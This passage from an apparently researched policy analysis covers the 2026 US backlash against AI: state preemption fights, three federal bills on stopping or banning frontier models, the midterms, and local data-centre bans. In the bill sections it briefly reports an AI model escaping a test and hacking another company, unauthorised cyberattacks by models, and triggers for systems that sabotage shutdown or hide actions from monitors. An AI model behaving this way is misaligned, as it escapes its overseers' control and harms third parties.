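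Under this theory, AI companies would have the most trouble influencing a bill to ban superintelligence, which makes headlines, and the least trouble influencing the definition of a "serious incident". Public anger could therefore produce a law while the industry writes the parts that determine how restrictive it is.

Schiff and Schiff, in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a comparison group received neither. Both kinds of message led more legislators to engage with the think tank's material, and the story did about as well as the expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject. However, following a link takes much less commitment than voting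 for a bill, and the emails came from a think tank rather than from angry constituents. The experiment suggests that people without technical knowledge can get a hearing if they have a story to tell, but it didn't test whether legislators moved by a story would write blunter laws.

### Accidents and sudden change

A focusing event is a sudden, visible accident or scandal that moves an issue up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland stressed that the public and officials learn of such an event at the same moment, so industry and government can't manage the news in private. The event's effect on policy depends on whether people have proposals ready. In the United States, earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policy because a community of scientists and engineers had earthquake proposals ready, while the equivalent community for hurricanes was much less developed.

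The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 shows that an accident can lead to targeted regulation. Congress had argued for years over who should pay for oil spills. After the accident, it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let tankers keep operating but made shipowners liable for spills and phased in double hulls.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy can stay stable for decades and then change suddenly. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, experts and companies runs a policy area, protected by its favourable public image. American nuclear power was one of their main cases. If that image turns bad, opponents find courts, states or congressional committees willing to take up the issue, and each new fight brings in more opponents. Unlike a thermostat, which counteracts change, this process amplifies it. Federal spending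 follows a similar pattern, with long periods of small adjustments interrupted by a few large jumps. Public opinion, party control and economic growth do not explain this pattern.

### Nothing, a measured rule or a ban

None of these scholars set out to explain why a government would ban a technology instead of auditing it, so the predictions that follow are inferences from their work. They also depend on veto points, the stages at which one actor, such as a president or a chamber of Congress, can stop a policy. A rough way to combine the theories is to say that a government acts when

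$$s \times R > V$$

where $R$ is demand for more policy, $s$ is salience from 0 to 1, and $V$ is the resistance from veto points and lobbies.

In the earlier example, demand was 40 before any law passed. With salience at 0.2 and resistance at 30, pressure is 8, so the government does not act. An accident then raises the preferred level to 75 and salience to 0.8. If the government still has almost no rules, demand is 55 and pressure is 44, which exceeds resistance, so it acts. If the audit law had already passed, demand would be 25 and pressure 20, too little for another law. An industry that blocks moderate rules may therefore face a larger jump in regulation later. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the argument is consistent.

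Pressure alone doesn't decide which kind of rule a government picks.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Few voters care | No action, or a rule that suits the industry |
| Many care, but one actor blocks a national law | No national law, and opponents try states, towns or courts |
| An accident, with a workable rule already drafted | A measured rule |
| An accident, with no such rule and an official who can act alone | A blunt rule |

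The last two rows depend on whether anyone can tell safer cases from riskier ones. Inspectors could see whether a tanker had a second hull. If regulators had no comparable test for dangerous AI models, stopping all models might be the only rule they could enforce quickly. A single official may be able to act without an accident or angry voters, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed, and can reverse the decision within weeks.

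Congress would find it much harder to reverse itself. Gilens and Page attribute a strong bias towards the status quo to the two chambers of Congress, the separation of powers and federalism. That bias normally protects developers from a moratorium. But once a pause like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill began, the pause would be the status quo, and anyone who could block or delay the new agency's rules could prolong it.

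## What has the backlash changed in the rules for frontier AI?

The backlash has changed which bills members of Congress write and how candidates campaign, but it has not yet produced a federal law that frontier developers must follow. States were free to pass their own AI laws unless Congress acted, so its bias towards the status quo worked against the many AI companies and investors that wanted those laws stopped. In May 2025, the House put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into its budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, and Congress has not agreed on a replacement. A year after the vote, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described AI as still subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, and that remained true in early December 2026.

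### Who stopped the freeze on state laws

The freeze was a form of preemption, in which a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter. State officials led the opposition. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against it in May 2025, as did 260 state legislators in June and seventeen Republican governors a few days before the vote. Child-safety groups, musicians' organisations and some of Trump's own allies also campaigned against it.

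The best evidence that this pressure changed a vote comes from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. In the last two days, she agreed with Ted Cruz, who led the push for the freeze in the Senate, on a five-year version with exemptions for laws protecting children and artists. Campaigners attacked the exemptions as too weak. About a day later she abandoned the deal and moved to delete the freeze. She had criticised the freeze before, though, so the campaigners may only have stopped her from giving way.

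The size of the majority proves much less. Once Cruz had lost, he voted to delete the freeze too, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Many of the 99 were presumably joining the winning side. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, and would probably have done so whatever voters thought of AI. The senators were deciding who may regulate AI, not how strictly, so a senator who wanted no rules for frontier models could still have voted to leave the matter to the states.

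States have continued to oppose federal preemption of their AI laws. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), now considers a broad federal override unlikely, because Democrats have generally treated federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

### State laws that came before the backlash

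California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and WilmerHale describes the New York and Illinois laws as copies of it. New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. As a result, the law that takes effect in January 2027 mainly requires disclosure, which is the mildest kind of restriction.

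Illinois's SB 315 belongs on the same step. Two California bills deal with the people who audit developers' work, and neither would stop anyone from building a model. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors.

Public anger doesn't explain these laws very well. Data centres were a "practical non-issue" as recently as 2025, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres. Hochul signed the RAISE Act before the AI security incidents of 2026. Illinois acted later, but the sponsors of a federal bill already listed SB 315 among existing state statutes in July 2026.

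A better explanation is that Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and that New York and Illinois had a moderate text to copy. Steady public concern since 2023 probably made it safe for legislators to vote yes, but it didn't make the laws strict. New York's governor, who could have vetoed the bill, got its strictest part removed.

### Three federal bills

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another AI company, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government stop an AI model. The sponsors had already been writing the bills before the disclosure. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped 13 July, and POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) puts OpenAI's disclosure only "days" before the introduction, so the text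 was probably older than the news. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill's Republican author. The hack may have affected when the sponsors introduced their bills, and it surely got them more attention.

The third bill, from Sanders and Casar, followed in September.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
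|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | None, the bill applies once it becomes law |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, then a new agency |
| Scope | One developer's named models, including training and internal use | One company's system, in proportion to the incident | All advanced AI development, and superintelligence |
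| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated | Pause until the agency is in place, ban permanent |
| Place on the scale | Disclosure, audit and conditional emergency order | Disclosure and conditional emergency order | Moratorium and permanent ban |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee, with a rewrite under way | Introduced in the House | Introduced in both chambers |

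The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as the model giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, or evading its developer's control.

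The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. That order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it as often as new findings supported it. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so even an unjustified order might stay in force for six weeks.

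The bill's trigger is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable possibility of disaster. Read literally, the definition would cover a model that carries such a risk today, even if nobody expected harm for years. A court might read it more narrowly.

In other ways the bill would allow narrower restrictions than the June order against Anthropic's models. The Secretary could restrict particular uses or users, or let a model keep running with specified safeguards. The Secretary could also still exclude all foreigners, which could again force a company to switch a model off for everyone. Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, says the emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic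 risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The provision would protect developers from improvised orders, unless officials gave a different reason, such as export control.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary could act only after an incident. The possible triggers include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitor. The broadest trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that cheated on a task might arguably meet that definition. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

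The bill that reporters linked most closely to the July hack also might not clearly have covered it. The bill's triggers apply only to conduct "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. OpenAI's model was in a test when it broke out and attacked another company. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, and OpenAI could argue that it hadn't.

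A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to court. The order would have no expiry date, so a temporary shutdown could last until the department or a court ended it. The bill's listed actions concern running a system and giving people access to it, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers training.

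The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply without an incident or a finding about a particular model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of its criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Today's frontier models already write some of their developers' internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If a model had to meet only one or two of the criteria rather than all of them, the ban could apply to models that companies are using now.

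### Why Congress did not act in September

By mid-September 2026, AI companies themselves were warning about the national security risks of their models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains why no bill moved. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, had been working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but hadn't released it. His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect anything to get a vote.

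Supporters of regulation also disagreed with each other. The FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put off some Democrats and AI-safety advocates. Roll Call reported that the override would last three years, though Trahan's summary includes no end date. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. But removing preemption risked losing Republicans, because it was part of what the bill offered people who wanted one national rule.

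John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried a smaller measure, a kill switch that the companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably until the new Congress met in January.

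Polls at the time showed a lot of support for much stronger measures. In a CNBC survey that autumn, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted them to continue, as UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader control what their chambers vote on, so they could leave the issue alone without voting against the public. Several senators said Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week.

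Trump and the companies reached an agreement instead. At the end of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, they agreed mostly to voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though the Accord leaves room for later regulation. These measures are close to the audit step, but they are not legally binding.

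It is hard to say how much the backlash contributed to the Accord. With an election five weeks away, Trump had a reason to look active. But he was still encouraging "self-policing", and several of the companies' leaders had already called for some kind of government oversight. The Accord gave the companies a public commitment they could meet without waiting for Congress, and Trump didn't have to give up his opposition to binding rules.

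### Were the midterms an AI election?

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Several law firms and news sites quoted the combined 56% as proof that AI had moved the election.

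Large election polls have little sampling error. SSRS, a polling firm, surveyed tens of thousands of voters for the Associated Press and other outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). But the question behind the 56% named AI and data centres, and voters who called them a major factor could say the same about prices, crime and corruption. When NBC asked voters in October to name the most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres.

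A factor can also be major without changing a vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres could truthfully call them crucial to her vote and still vote as she would have anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. Opposition that broad must include many Republican voters.

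Reason argues that data centres did matter to the result. Voters' main worry about them was electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living as their top issue in October may have been thinking partly of data centres. Almost no national politician except Trump spoke up for data centres, and his party lost badly. Voters also backed restrictions in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Even so, Reason calls it "silly" to attribute such a lopsided result to one issue when Trump was unpopular on almost everything.

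In the advertising data, however, Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason argues that the issue did little to set Democrats apart because both parties had turned against data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to stop issuing permits for them and still lost. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message, in which case it didn't cause their poor results. To measure the effect, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after the campaign, or show data-centre advertisements only in randomly chosen areas.

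Even if the effect were real, Congress could learn little from it about how voters want frontier models regulated. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and someone who voted against a higher electricity bill would not necessarily support stricter testing of models that might escape their developers' control.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework for AI, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. Public First, which favours tighter rules, followed a few months later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on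 condition that none of it was spent on elections.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for the Intercept, Sledge (2026) adds up the two networks' spending from official campaign finance records. They spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The networks then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. UA.News relays a separate CNBC count of about $78.5 million in total. That figure is higher, probably because CNBC included more groups, but 74% of it also went to primaries.

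Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Leading the Future had set out to make an example of Bores, who wrote a state AI law, and it did. But Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him, and a committee supported by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to HR NEWS (2026). Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. With so much money on each side, nobody can tell how any of the spending affected the result.

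Sledge's sources see the later retreat as a sign that the industry had learned how unpopular it was. This is plausible, though the main source quoted, Rick Claypool, works for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics. A lobby might also prefer safe seats because it can be certain that the candidates it backs will be in Congress when it wants a meeting. Leading the Future's riskier bets mostly failed. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost despite more than $2 million in support, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But she and the other losing Republicans named in the article were running in a terrible year for their party.

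*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having fought the MAGA movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The funders evidently thought voters would respond better to almost any other message than to the case for AI. Their approach is consistent with expecting to do best when voters aren't thinking about AI.

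### What changed after the election

The clearest change to a frontier AI bill since the midterms is in how the FRONTIER Act treats state laws. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan was ready to go ahead without him. She had needed a Republican partner in July to advance the bill in a Republican House, but would no longer need one from January.

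More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. The group Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. None of the three bills had become law by early December. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

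Voter opinion and the security incidents seem to have affected different parts of these bills. The emergency powers address hacking and loss of control, which is what went wrong in July, but not electricity prices or jobs. Their sponsors drafted them before the election and, at least for the Kill Switch Act, apparently before the hack became public. The change on preemption came after the election, with no new incident to explain it. But it followed from the Democratic majorities, which voters may have elected for reasons that had little to do with AI.

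The two causes are also hard to separate, because an incident can change opinion. Pew's measure of concern about AI was flat up to June 2026, and Pew would need to ask the same question again to find out whether the July hack changed it.

Trump remains the main obstacle to any new law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that a bill has to survive his veto, and that this favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Ending a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, takes 60 senators, which would require four Republicans. Some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, but defying a president of their own party would be harder.

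A serious accident could change these numbers quickly. WilmerHale expects that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and give lawmakers more room for sweeping measures. Birkland's work on disasters suggests that the policy response depends on which proposals are ready. Congress now has detailed text for conditional orders against a single model, as well as a bill that would pause all advanced AI development.

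## Why have the strictest limits fallen on data centres?

The backlash against AI produced its first bans in local land-use law, where a few hundred people can force a vote and the president has no veto. More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved a moratorium or ban on data centres before the midterms, according to Truthout (2026), a left-wing news site. These measures restrict buildings, and none limits what a developer may train or release.

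### Why land use came first

The harms of a data centre fall on the people who live near it, who may lose farmland, hear the machinery and worry about their water and electricity bills. But a dangerous model is no more of a threat to people living near its servers than to anyone else.

Local officials also have the power to refuse a data centre without knowing anything about AI, because they decide how land may be used and which companies get tax breaks. Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned more than 500 acres beside a proposed campus from "rural residential" to "light industrial". Residents reversed the decision in four referendums, each with at least 79% of the vote, as WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports.

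A local vote can take very few signatures to trigger. Upper Sandusky, another Ohio city, required 212 valid signatures. An organiser quoted in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized* said campaigners were 20 short with hours to go but finished with 229. A proposed statewide ban needed 413,487 signatures and did not make the 2026 ballot.

Courts and clerks have stopped some public votes on data centres. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

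Maine shows how much veto points matter, because a moratorium on data centres failed at the state level but succeeded in towns. In April 2026 the legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). The bill covered data centres of 20 megawatts or more and set up a council to plan for them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, which later fell through anyway. The moratorium would probably have become law if legislators had accepted that exemption, but instead towns began passing their own.

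### From Port Washington to the midterms

In April, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for tax districts above $10 million, which cities use to help pay for development. Builders were already at work there on a large data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The measure added a hurdle for future projects but did not ban them. Business groups had sued, and a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). City officials said they "largely agree" with the business groups but had no choice about holding the vote. That same month, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had voted to approve a $6 billion data centre.

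Later votes went further. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). In September, Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a 12-month moratorium by 1,335 to 143. The developer had already withdrawn its proposal, and the planning board's chair said the pause would give the town time to consider a permanent ban (NHPR, 2026, *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers*).

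The largest set of votes came on 3 November. News reports disagree about what voters passed, and some describe every result as a ban. The most careful count is by Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election reference site. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 contests, with voters approving 27 measures against data centres and defeating 13 in favour of them.

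| Type of result | Number | Effect on building |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Stops all new data centres in the area |
| Partial ban | 12 | Stops large ones, or all with narrow exceptions |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Stops development for a time |
| New zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Adds conditions |
| Rezoning, land use or developer agreement rejected | 6 | Obstructs particular sites |
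| Advisory question | 9 | None directly |

Only half of the 40 were therefore bans or moratoria. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) wrongly describes all the industry's defeats as bans or moratoria. It also reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, voted to restrict data centres, but every Illinois measure in Bonatesta's count was advisory.

Ohio did not ban data centres statewide either, although The Conversation (2026) says it did. Of 21 local measures there, three banned data centres outright and eight banned those above a power limit. The limit was 25 megawatts everywhere except Urbana, where it was 7.5. The campaign for a statewide ban is now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

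Some reports say "more than 40" because they count differently. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot*, uses the figure for measures on ballots, not measures that passed. A rival tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting found 44 results for limits and one against, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Maine could explain the whole gap. Bonatesta counts four measures there, while O'Connor, in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, lists eight. Maine's Secretary of State doesn't report local questions, as Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes, so trackers have to get results from each town.

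Sources disagree even on whether North Berwick, Maine, approved a permanent ban. O'Connor reports that it passed with 78% of the vote, while Budion reports in *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots* that it failed by 738 to 1,698. Bonatesta's list fits O'Connor's account better, because it includes a partial ban in Maine and names Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place where limits lost, but settling the question would require North Berwick's official count.

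These numbers don't show how the average American town would vote. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, so they appeared mainly where opponents had already organised. Towns whose residents were content with a project would have had little reason to hold a vote.

It is also hard to say how blunt the partial bans are. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that a 25-megawatt cap roughly separates ordinary data centres from "hyperscale" ones, the huge campuses that alarm people most. Critics doubt that the number has a clear technical basis. The distinction makes little difference to frontier developers, because the campuses they want are far above the cap.

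### Are these votes verdicts on AI?

National polls show that data centres are unpopular well beyond the towns that voted. In the August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults that The Conversation describes, 65% opposed building them in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Gallup found in May that about seven in ten people were opposed. Another August survey, published by Heatmap, found 75% opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Ohio, where voters passed many limits, a university poll in October found 55% opposed.

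The August survey let people explain their opposition in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into broad groups:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, including noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Respondents to Gallup's poll also cited the environment, water, noise and possible health risks.

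The low figure for utility costs is surprising, because Reason had called electricity prices voters' main worry about data centres, and WVXU's reporter heard the same from Ohioans who already struggled to pay their bills. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers grouped the answers, since one reply they quote as an example of "quality of life" also mentions energy. Ohioans who turned out to vote on a nearby project may also have worried more about bills than people in a national sample did.

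A small but not negligible minority of opponents cite distrust of AI. They make up at most about a fifth of the opposition, even if the 13% is a share of everyone surveyed rather than of opponents alone. Their complaints about AI vary. One respondent wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe before being deployed on a massive scale, which is close to the case for licensing frontier models. Another might have been thinking of chatbots in schools.

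Opposition to AI itself does not seem to be the main reason people oppose data centres. In Annenberg's repeated survey, opposition to a local data centre rose sharply while demand for AI regulation barely moved. If people were using data centres as a stand-in for AI, the two should have risen together. Some people may still vote against data centres because they oppose AI and have no other way to vote on it. Their concerns about AI may also go unstated, because a council hearing on land use is a more natural place to discuss water and noise than runaway models.

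The other evidence comes from the campaigners. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the Upper Sandusky ban, says she objects to tax incentives and the limited opportunities for public input, not to AI or development in general (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*, 2026). Joliet's residents had spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and lorries, and their opposition to data centres continued that fight.

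Many voters hadn't thought much about data centres. In Sabattus, Maine, two thirds backed a 180-day ban, but O'Connor found that many residents were only mildly interested. Some Maine voters learned of their town's measure when they arrived at the polls. People with no strong feelings about data centres can therefore still produce a lopsided result if they see no reason to want one.

A survey could separate the two motives by describing the same building, with the same noise and power use, to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one group that it would train AI models. The difference in opposition between the groups would measure how much AI itself adds.

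Politicians have not waited for that evidence. Right after the election, Greg Casar, co-author of the superintelligence ban, called for AI company executives to testify before Congress and described the data-centre revolt as an early sign of a larger revolt over AI. The votes may therefore help bring about stricter rules for models, even if most of the people who cast them were concerned about water.

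### Secret deals and public bargains

People in these disputes often complain about secrecy. O'Connor reports that developers sometimes keep quiet because they fear a backlash. Local officials in Jay learned of the data centre planned for their town only after the Bangor Daily News wrote about it. According to 404 Media, Maine's Senate voted for the moratorium days after reporters exposed a secretive plan. The timing suggests the news helped the bill, but legislators were already considering it.

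Some companies have made officials sign secrecy agreements that stop them from telling residents what they know about a project. Google and other companies have announced they will no longer require these agreements. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, responded to the November results with a voluntary pledge on transparency and community investment.

The vote in Harwood suggests that secrecy alone is not enough to cause a ban. Residents of this town of about 800 learned in September 2025 that Applied Digital planned a large data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. Campaigners proposed a ballot measure that would have required extra review of industrial projects. They needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. But about three quarters of some 430 voters rejected the measure, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026).

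Harwood's residents had no say while the main decision was still open. By the time they voted, the building was going up and the town stood to collect taxes from it. A councilman warned that the measure might lead Applied Digital to take its site, and the revenue, out of the city. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and its own organiser said the ballot wording would have made him vote no.

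In Ashville, Ohio, 82% of voters rejected an agreement that village officials had negotiated with the developer EdgeConneX for two proposed buildings. It's hard to know whether voters disliked the terms, the buildings or the way officials had handled the process.

Perry, also in Ohio, passed the measure that comes closest to a community benefits agreement. It requires data-centre developers who want tax incentives to post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue, and it sets noise rules. It won 87% of the vote, more than any of the eleven Ohio bans, which got between 61% and 82%. Perry's voters had no ban on the same ballot, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred one.

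None of the cases in Perry, Jay, Harwood and Sunbury shows what happens when a developer consults residents before settling on a site. Perry's terms came from a ballot measure, and residents in Jay and Harwood discovered the plans late. In Sunbury, an Amazon executive went on local television in October to answer questions about a planned $2 billion data centre, a few weeks before 79% of voters approved a ban that could stop it.

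The National Law Review advises developers that early outreach and benefits agreements can build support and make a ballot challenge less likely. The advice is sensible, but it isn't backed by a comparison of projects that did this with projects that didn't. Donald Trump has claimed that unpopular data centres become "extremely popular" once a company agrees to pay the community, but Truthout notes that he gave no proof.

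The election results can't isolate the effect of consultation. Redbud's tracker sorts measures by type, state and who placed them on the ballot, but not by how the developer had treated residents. Even with that information, a simple comparison would mislead, because companies may consult mainly where they expect trouble, or mainly where the town is already friendly. A convincing study would need to start with a list of similar proposed sites, including those that never reached a ballot, and record what residents were offered before anyone knew how they would react. Ideally, a developer would choose at random which towns to consult early.

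Upper Sandusky complicates the inclusion claim further. Residents filled public meetings and questioned officials until the developer, Smartland Energy, withdrew its zoning request. They then passed a ban with nearly 77% of the vote. In both Upper Sandusky and Nottingham, opponents still wanted a rule against future proposals after they had defeated the first.

### How far can a local ban reach?

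A town that bans data centres can't stop companies from building them elsewhere. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, expected developers to move projects rather than abandon them if Ohioans voted for restrictions, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). Data-centre capacity under construction in the United States grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, so the bans that towns were already passing had not stopped the boom. That figure predates the November votes and doesn't reflect their effect.

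The new limits also leave many projects unaffected. WVXU expects Ohio developments that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned, and state laws often protect existing approvals. Most Maine moratoria are in small towns that would probably never have attracted a large data centre. UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes* reports that OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a planned campus in Ohio. That is 320 times the 25-megawatt cap, and none of the local votes WVXU lists was about that campus.

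Local opposition still delays developers and costs them money. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous ten months. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that the $98 billion covers eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. A single $17 billion development near Atlanta, which a 180-day moratorium put on hold, makes up more than a sixth of that total. Developers were also proposing far more projects by then, so there were more for opponents to fight.

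Delay hurts some companies more than others. The National Law Review notes that sites with approvals and power become more valuable when new ones are harder to get. A developer that secured its sites early might therefore gain from the bans while a newer rival pays more to catch up, regardless of how carefully either company tests its models.

Companies would find it much harder to move their data centres elsewhere if whole states banned them. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has endorsed a moratorium, and Gina Hinojosa in Texas has called for one until the state has more thorough regulation. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A long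 halt there would probably slow frontier development more than any town's ban could. Building abroad may also be difficult, since Trump threatened after the midterms to penalise American companies that do so.

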